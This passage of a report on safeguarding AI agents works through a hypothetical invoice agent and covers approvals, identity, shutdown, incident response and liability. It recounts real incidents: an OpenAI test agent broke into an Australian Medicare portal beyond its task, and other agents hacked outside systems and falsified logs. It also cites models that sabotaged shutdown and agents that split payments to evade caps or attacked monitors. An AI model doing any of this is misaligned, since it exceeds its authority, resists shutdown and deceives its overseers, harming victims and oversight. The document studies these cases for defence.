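A rate limit restricts how often the agent can act. The agent handles about 500 invoices on a working day, so a limit of 100 payments an hour would rarely affect its normal work but would interrupt a fault that sent thousands of payments. The limit might also delay legitimate payments at the end of the month.

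None of this does much about the agent's ordinary mistakes, which cost €2,000 each on average. The payment software could catch some of them by checking every total against the purchase order. If it caught 70% of the mistakes, their yearly cost would fall from €240,000 to €72,000, below the board's limit of €100,000. The 70% is a guess until the manufacturer tests the check.

### Approval before an action

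Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to check an invoice properly. Checking all 10,000 would take 333 hours a month, which is more than two full-time jobs, so the manufacturer might as well have the clerks pay the invoices themselves.

If 600 invoices a month exceed €5,000, checking only those takes 20 hours. But nobody checks the other 9,400, so a fraudster can ask for €4,900 to avoid the check. Koch uses the same €5,000 threshold as an illustrative figure in an example about a purchasing agent.

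The manufacturer can cover part of that gap by basing approvals on the type of action as well as the amount. If 40 suppliers change their bank details each month and it takes ten minutes to confirm each change by phone, checking them all takes less than seven hours. Checking a random 1% of the smaller invoices would take another three. The sample would probably miss any particular fraud, but it would help show how often the agent makes mistakes. Together with the approvals based on amount, these checks take about 30 hours a month, less than a tenth of the time needed to approve everything.

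People review requests less carefully when they have to approve them constantly. NIST compares this to an attack in which thieves send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can teach people to click "allow" without reading. The comparison includes no measured rate for agents, so it is a reason to test reviewers, not evidence of how many frauds they will miss. At an October conference on authentication, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo also warned that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

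One remedy is to approve a plan instead of every step. NIST mentions work on "flight plans", in which a person agrees in advance what an agent may do. For the invoice agent, the finance manager could approve a list of 30 payments each morning, and the software would block any payment not on the list. This would save her time, but she would still need to read the list.

ASD adds that designers or operators must decide when the agent needs approval, since an agent that can classify its own actions as low-risk can skip that approval. The reviewer should also see the original invoice, the purchase order and the verified account number, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can do little to check whether it is accurate.

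Requiring approval does not stop a dishonest approver. If the same clerk can submit a false invoice and approve it, the manufacturer needs a second person to approve the payment.

### Undoing, isolating and releasing in stages

The manufacturer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the payment software holds each payment for 24 hours, a clerk can cancel one that looks wrong. This helps only if somebody checks the payments during that time, and a supplier who is about to miss payroll may not be able to wait. The accounting software can also keep old versions of supplier records so that staff can undo a bad change. A company can restore an earlier version of the agent after a bad update, as ASD recommends, but that won't recover an email the agent has already sent.

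Isolation limits what a failing agent can reach. National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use computing environments and a strict list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway. The agencies also warn that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these arrangements. The manufacturer could keep the agent away from personnel files and let it add to its log but not edit past entries. It cannot isolate the agent from invoices, so isolation would not stop a false invoice that arrives by the normal route.

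Staged release starts with little access and increases it as evidence builds up. The agent might begin by drafting payments, then pay existing suppliers up to €500, then up to €10,000. ASD recommends reducing access after failures as well as expanding it after successes. Before the first stage, the manufacturer should write down what would trigger each change, because a finance department that has got used to the agent will not want to give it up. A first month without incidents is weak evidence about fraud, since attackers may not have found the mailbox yet.

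### Why the agent needs its own identity

If the invoice agent logs in with a clerk's password, the bank cannot tell which of them sent a payment, and the manufacturer cannot cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. If the agent has its own identity, the manufacturer can give it less access than the clerk has and revoke that access in seconds.

NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. Biometric Update reports that, besides the separate identity, temporary access and unalterable record already mentioned, the tenets call for making each agent traceable to whoever launched it, involving people when the stakes rise, and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

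Separating permission from decision is the least familiar of these. The model can decide to pay anyone, but other software decides whether the payment goes through. That software should apply fixed rules, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. A model that judged its own permissions might give a different answer when an email sounded urgent.

The tenets work together. NIST gives the example of the confused deputy, which takes four of them to stop. For the invoice agent, a record of delegation would show that the manufacturer authorised payments only to existing suppliers. Least privilege would remove the agent's power to change those suppliers' accounts. The rules would be kept outside the model, and the payment software would apply them the same way every time. If the rules were inside the model, an attacker who fooled it could get round them.

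How the agent proves its identity also matters. Many early agents use a long-lived API key, a string of characters that gives access to a service. NIST points out that such a key does not prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in files and logs. A credential that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief. Some newer credentials work only for the agent that received them.

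An agent's identity still needs managing after the agent starts work. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a study in which the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, warns of identities that remain after their agents are gone and of "identity drift", where an agent's abilities change but its permissions don't. If the manufacturer retires the invoice agent but forgets to revoke its bank credential, nobody may notice when someone else uses it.

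A valid identity does not show that an action is legitimate. When a planted instruction hijacks the agent, the agent still logs in with its own credential, and the bank still recognises it. Identity controls limit what the hijacked agent can do and help investigators trace its actions. Identifying suppliers' agents is harder, because the manufacturer does not issue their credentials.

### The Berkeley checkpoints and the Stanford critique

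The Berkeley Agentic AI Profile recommends checkpoints at which an agent's activity triggers human oversight. The trigger can be a quantity, such as how long the agent has worked unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other software. It can also be a type of event, such as a request outside the agent's scope.

PPC Land reports that the profile calls for automatic emergency stops when an agent goes outside its authorised access or crosses a risk threshold. Organisations should decide in advance when to shut down a whole system and when to shut down only part of it, for example by withdrawing one permission. They should keep a manual shutdown method as a last resort and prevent the agent from interfering with any of these measures.

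Stanford Law School published a critique of the profile in March 2026. The article argues that agents plan, use tools and delegate within a single cycle, so they have already made the important decisions by the time a threshold triggers a checkpoint. It recommends a gate instead, where a person authorises a sensitive action before the agent takes it.

The argument applies to checkpoints based on quantities. Suppose the invoice agent must stop for review after 100 calls and makes five calls for each payment. It can send 20 payments before a review, totalling €10 million if each is for €500,000.

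The criticism is less fair to the profile as a whole. Under the profile, a request outside the agent's scope can trigger a checkpoint before the agent acts on it. PPC Land's account also includes human approval for external communications, mandatory review of high-risk actions, and checks on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The claim that agents do not work in steps where a checkpoint would fit also undermines Stanford's own remedy, a gate, which needs a separate action to stop. Agents do take such actions. Koch explains that their requests to tools pass through software that can inspect them before they take effect.

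Gates can also miss problems because they check each action separately. When the agent splits a €25,000 bill into three payments, each one looks acceptable, but a checkpoint that counts or totals the payments might reveal the pattern. The manufacturer should use gates for actions that it can't undo and checkpoints for problems that build up slowly.

The article's criticism of shutdown is stronger. Stopping an agent does not stop any helpers it has created and shared its credentials with. If the finance manager switches off the invoice agent at ten o'clock, three helpers with their own copies of the bank credential could still be making payments at noon. Partial shutdown doesn't solve this unless someone knows that the helpers exist.

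The remedy is mostly good identity management. Each helper should have its own short-lived credential, linked to the parent's, so that revoking the parent's also revokes the helpers'. ASD recommends expiry times for delegated access and a record of who granted what to whom. The bank should also check that the credential is still valid at every payment. If it relied on a 15-minute expiry time instead, helpers working at the limit of 100 payments an hour could send another 25 payments after revocation, worth €250,000 at €10,000 each. Payments already waiting at the bank need to be cancelled separately.

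Stanford also objects that the profile recommends shutdown without explaining how to shut down an agent that treats shutdown as an obstacle. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. That figure comes from particular test conditions and does not predict what the invoice agent would do, but the objection is reasonable. The manufacturer should not rely on the agent to obey a stop instruction. The bank can refuse the agent's credential, which works whether or not the agent complies.

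The critique therefore justifies adding to the profile, but not discarding it. The article calls for layered controls, including limits on the rate and scope of an agent's actions, containment between agents, and recovery. These controls are sensible, but the article gives no test results for them.

### Testing the controls

Testers should assume that a fraudster has already tricked the model. They can use the agent's credential in the test system to attempt forbidden actions themselves. If the payment software blocks these actions, the control works even if a fraudulent email deceives the model.

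| Control | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Try to change a supplier's bank details | The accounting software refuses |
| Payment limits | Try to pay €10,001, then the same amount in two parts to a newly changed account | The software refuses the large payment and any part that takes the total above €10,000 |
| Approval | Mix altered invoices with real ones | Reviewers reject them and can explain why |
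| Reversal | Restore yesterday's supplier records | The restored records match yesterday's |
| Isolation | Try to contact an address that isn't on the permitted list | The network blocks it and alerts someone |
| Revocable identity | Revoke the agent's credential | The agent loses access and the clerks do not |
| Shutdown | Stop the main agent while helpers are working | No further payments leave the bank |

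Tests of human reviewers need larger samples. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted invoices, their detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Catching 108 of 120 over six months would narrow it to roughly 83% to 95%. The manufacturer should make sure nobody can pay the planted invoices.

The manufacturer should also test the controls together. If a filter misses 10% of false invoices and reviewers miss 10%, only 1% get past both if the misses are independent. They may not be, because a forgery good enough to pass the filter may also look good to a reviewer. In the worst case, both miss the same 10% and the second control adds nothing. A payment limit complements the filter better because it works the same way however good the forgery is.

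The results should include how much the controls disrupt legitimate work, such as by delaying payments or wrongly blocking invoices. Koch warns that people will bypass controls that make a system unusable. For example, a clerk who lends the agent her password, even for a day, can undo most of the protections in the table.

### When the user is the adversary

Most of these controls assume that the organisation running the agent wants it to act safely. In severe misuse, the person instructing the agent intends the harm, so they will approve harmful steps and remove any limits they can change. The controls therefore have to come from the developer, or from others that the user doesn't control, such as companies that sell DNA.

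Developers can first limit what a model is trained on and what it outputs. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile calls for removing harmful CBRN information from training data, and for either training models to refuse requests for it or filtering their output with classifiers. An agent with web access may still find some of the removed information.

Access controls determine who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. A developer might give the public a restricted version and give biologists at a known institute fuller access after checking who they are and why they need it. This protects useful research better than refusing everybody. It fails if someone steals a biologist's account or if a biologist is the attacker, so the developer still needs to monitor approved users.

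Screening looks for signs of misuse in what people ask and do. It has to consider a user's requests together, because attackers can divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as the group that misused Claude Code did. Screening can also happen outside the AI system. For example, a DNA supplier can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, whichever model helped the customer write it. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening together to remove most of the added risk, but their figures do not show how much each measure would contribute.

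All the developer's other controls depend on the security of the model. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy without the developer's account checks or filters, and the developer cannot revoke that copy. Anyone can do the same if the developer publishes the weights, so it has to judge the danger before release. To make theft harder, a developer can restrict which staff and programs can read the weights and how fast data can leave the building. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte an hour, copying them takes about six weeks, which gives the security team time to notice. National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA are particularly concerned about agents copying weights, and the same limit would slow an agent.

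The manufacturer cannot secure the developer's weights or screen the developer's other customers, but it can keep strangers from using its agent as a free chatbot by letting the agent send emails only about invoices. If a stranger emails the agent for help with a virus, the agent should not reply, and the email should go to a clerk.

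## Responding to incidents and assigning responsibility

Even with good controls, the invoice agent will probably pay the wrong account one day. The manufacturer then has to limit the damage, find the cause, tell the people affected and decide who bears the loss. It should plan these steps in advance, because a clerk who discovers a €10,000 payment to a stranger on a Friday evening has no time to look up who is allowed to call the bank.

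### Control incidents and cyber security incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, which differ from cyber security incidents in that the AI system is the source of the problem rather than the target.

One event can be both a control incident and a cyber security incident. If the invoice agent can't open a supplier's website and guesses a password to fetch a missing invoice, the manufacturer has a control incident and the supplier has a cyber security incident. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority. When the invoice agent splits a €25,000 bill to get round a €10,000 cap, it doesn't break into any computer, so a company that watches only for intruders would not record the incident.

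The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. An example is a split bill that the payment software detects and blocks. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that organisations and countries need near-miss records they can compare. Each record would state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained the event and what followed.

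### The ten practices, stage by stage

The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but most also suit companies that only use such agents.

The first two practices prepare for incidents. The first calls for technical controls, such as limited access and a quick way to stop the agent, most of which the manufacturer already has. It also calls for a written policy that sets out the response to each foreseeable scenario, with software to enforce it. In the second, staff agree on how to score an incident's severity, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. The manufacturer could time how long the finance manager takes in a drill to revoke the agent's credential and reach the bank's fraud team, and could give suppliers a phone number that a person answers.

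The third and fourth practices concern detection. National Law Review explains that in the third, operators monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also place "canaries", bait that no legitimate task would touch. A fake personnel file would work for the invoice agent, since opening it would show that the agent's access limits had failed. The fourth practice is to test the monitors themselves. Operators should assume that the agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor, such as an instruction aimed at a second AI model that reads the logs.

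The response stage begins with evidence, which the fifth practice covers. Investigators need the exact model version, time-stamped logs that the agent cannot alter, and a record of the actions that controls rejected. People should verify the main facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation. The Hugging Face investigators lacked that independence because they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

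The sixth practice is to stop the affected agent, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials they used and rebuild whatever they compromised. The order matters because if the IT department wipes the agent's computer to restart payments before anyone has investigated, nobody will learn why it paid a stranger.

Keeping so much evidence can conflict with privacy, a problem that participants in NIST's workshop also raised, according to MeriTalk. The logs contain suppliers' emails, so the manufacturer should decide beforehand how long to keep them and who may read them. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If the log for each invoice takes up one megabyte, a year of logs fits in 120 gigabytes.

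Recovery is the seventh practice. Before restarting the agent, the operator rebuilds it from a verified version, fixes the weakness and checks that every control works. The operator then replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and records the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the agencies also ask developers for repairs that don't make future problems harder to detect, because a model that learns from every case its monitor flags might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

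The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, to government and to the public. Affected parties include organisations whose systems the agent used only to reach others. In voluntary reports to government, a company should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems the agent compromised. Although reporting is the fifth stage, it should start early. In the case of the €10,000 payment, the manufacturer calls the bank first, before anyone has found the cause.

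The practices have no legal force, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. A manufacturer that never adopted them might therefore have to explain why in court.

### Why prompt injection falls outside the definition

An agent's action counts as a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to take it. Because prompt injection plants an instruction, the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, even when the agent's action is identical to an uninstructed one.

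Incidents that an agent causes by itself need different repairs from those in which someone manipulates it, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. If the agent split a bill by itself, the investigator looks at how the developer trained the model and why no limit stopped it. If the agent followed instructions in a fraudster's email, the investigator looks for the fraudster and for other companies that received the same email. Mixing the two kinds of incident would also make it harder to see whether models are becoming easier or harder to control.

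Parnes (2026), a security vendor executive with a commercial interest in the subject, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection is partly unfair, because the eighth practice is devoted to notifying victims and giving them timelines and transcripts. It applies better to deployers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A company whose released agent obeys a malicious email is outside both that audience and the definition.

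Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a more practical objection from an article sponsored by another security vendor, BeyondTrust. During an incident, usually nobody knows what the agent was trying to do. The investigator has its identity, its permissions and a list of its actions.

A company should base its alarm on what an agent did, whatever the cause. Suppose an agent sends €9,800 to an unknown account, and five minutes later nobody can tell whether it misread a digit, obeyed a fraudster or found a shortcut. In each case, the supplier who was owed the money is still unpaid, and staff should call the bank, revoke the agent's credential and save the logs. Defining control incidents by their cause works for classifying them afterwards. However, buyers should be careful with a vendor's claim of "no control incidents last year", which could be true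 even if fraudsters hijacked the agent every month.

NIST plans guidance that may fill the gap. It intends to revise its general incident guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). According to MeriTalk, it may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST is also considering new guidance on logs. It has set no deadlines, so deployers need their own plans in the meantime.

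### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

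| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
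| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |

The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of access to personal information.

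The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found only by going back through what it described as billions of training and test runs. So the logs were good enough to identify the incident from, but nobody was watching for it at the time.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach but had not yet written to the agency. It then sent its email, which described a "security vulnerability", to an address for tip-offs from the public that staff checked once a day. In the passages Information Age quotes, OpenAI describes what the model did to the server but not why it went beyond its task. OpenAI did offer to brief the agency and supply evidence.

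Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to see the email, and the rest of the government did not learn of the incident for another week. A company that reports an incident should therefore phone a named person and state in the first sentence that an AI agent acted without authority. A company that might receive such a report needs an inbox that someone checks at weekends.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one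 case, described by the company, but the delay before notification is the right one to address.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both companies acknowledged that disclosure was voluntary and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

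In November, the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of cases where an AI system does not behave as intended. It also plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can impose large fines. The usefulness of the reporting requirement will depend on its deadlines and its definition of an out-of-control model, but Infobae notes that the announcement included neither.

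### Reporting duties and deadlines

Europe and some US states have reporting rules for developers of the most capable models, though New York's do not apply until January.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
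| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours |

A developer with users in Illinois should also check the current text of that state's SB 315 for the deadline, which may differ from deadlines in other states.

The Code's deadlines bind only the companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that Meta did not sign. Meta still has to follow the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

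A short deadline helps little if the incident doesn't have to be reported. California's list of reportable incidents covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, stolen weights that lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and probably meets none of these conditions. There is more room to argue that the Hugging Face breach qualifies, because some of the agents had experimented with falsifying their logs.

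The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gains time. In the Medicare case, no deadline would have started during the first 54 days. Under all three rules, the report goes to the developer's regulator. If OpenAI had told the EU within five days, Services Australia might still have heard nothing. A better rule would also require the developer to tell the victim and to monitor its agents closely enough to detect incidents.

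European law has already produced one dispute about which incidents must be reported. In May, OpenAI's systems used RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, to reach the internet. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, while OpenAI described the systems' tasks as harmless. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

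Lawyers and trainers disagree about other cases too. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI filed. A developer that is unsure should report, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed one.

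The manufacturer has none of these duties, but it has others. If its agent forwards a mailbox to a stranger, EU data protection law normally requires the manufacturer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Its contracts, insurer and bank may set shorter deadlines.

### Does the AI Act reach incidents during testing?

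The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked how developers secure their models, let outsiders evaluate them and monitor them after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

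On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information. The subjects that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen listed match those in the August requests, so these may be the same requests. Euronews reported no finding that either company had broken the law.

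The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission's spokesman says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects that market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who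 led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, dispute this and warn of gaps in the law.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, explains that the AI Act is product law, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. If that is correct, a developer has to consider a possible escape in advance, at least for a model it goes on to sell.

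No court has settled the question, but Scannell has the stronger argument when a model never leaves the laboratory's own systems. His argument is weaker when customers can already use the model, because the company has placed it on the market even if it is also testing it again. The official's position, that the law applies once something escapes, is workable, but the law would then apply too late to make anyone design a safer test. That position would not help Australia either, because a breach of the Medicare portal has no obvious effect on the EU market.

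Regulators might achieve little even with a clear power to restrict models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut the restricted model down and moved to another. He would prefer regulators to specify safeguards, such as no internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

### The lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September, suing OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST is a non-profit and says it was not hacked itself. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely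 without merit".

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, the law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. A Californian company that deployed an invoice agent, for example, could not use that defense against an unpaid supplier.

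The section removes only that defence. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Under California's computer crime law, LASST will also have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST's right to sue is another weak point, because private parties normally need to have lost money or property to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over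 the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". No court had ruled on these claims when the state filed its case.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently. A court order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would matter much more.

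The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself. A company that searches its logs and reports what it finds gives plaintiffs material that it could have avoided creating by never looking. This is a good reason to make reports compulsory, so that honest companies are not at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could also protect near-miss reports from use in court, as some countries do in aviation, while leaving companies liable for actual harm.

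### Developer, deployer, evaluator or user

Responsibility should mostly fall on whoever had control, so the party that could most easily have prevented the harm should answer for it first. The table shows how this applies in several cases. A court may decide differently, depending on the country and the contract.

| What happened | Who should answer first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent escapes from the developer's own test | The developer | It chose the task, the access and the safeguards |
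| An outside evaluator leaves a test connected to the internet by mistake | The evaluator, and the developer if it never checked | The evaluator ran the test environment |
| The invoice agent misreads a total and overpays | The manufacturer | It let the agent pay without approval |
| An unannounced model update makes the agent guess at blurred totals | The developer, if it had promised notice; otherwise the manufacturer | Only the developer knew about the update |
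| A clerk has the agent pay a made-up invoice | The clerk | The agent did what he intended |
| A planted instruction sends a payment to a fraudster | The fraudster, then the manufacturer if nobody finds him | The manufacturer accepted strangers' email and set the payment limit |

The supplier does not need to work through this table. In most legal systems, paying a stranger does not cancel a debt, so the manufacturer still owes the supplier the money and has to recover its loss from someone else.

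In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that developers and deployers would soon build guardrails if they were strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. He adds that the word "rogue" lets companies shift blame to the agent. The best argument for strict liability is that victims rarely have the evidence to prove fault. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's test plans, and Services Australia did not know that an agent was involved until OpenAI told it.

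The argument against strict liability for developers is that they cannot control what their customers do. It would be odd to make a developer pay because a manufacturer gave an agent permission to send €500,000 to anyone. Strict liability therefore makes the most sense when a developer tests an agent with reduced safeguards and the agent harms an outsider, because the developer controls everything about the test and the outsider never agreed to take part.

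Europe has no special liability law for AI, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Benifei and others want a new proposal. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, so it would not cover the manufacturer's lost €10,000. Gori points out that the directive also lets makers argue that a product left their control against their will, which raises the question of how hard they tried to prevent that.

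Inside a company, several people can each assume that somebody else is responsible. The EU Code asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) examines these roles. The manufacturer could copy this on a small scale, with the board overseeing the risk, the finance manager owning it, the IT security team monitoring the agent, and an internal auditor checking that the others do their jobs. None of these roles should go to the clerk who approves the payments.

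The manufacturer should agree on the remaining responsibilities with its AI suppliers before an incident occurs. Each contract should state how quickly the supplier must report an incident or a model update, which logs the manufacturer can obtain, and who pays if the model fails in a way the manufacturer could not have detected. Many standard contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If those fees are €30,000 and the agent can lose €500,000, the manufacturer bears nearly all the risk and should lower the agent's payment limit or buy insurance.
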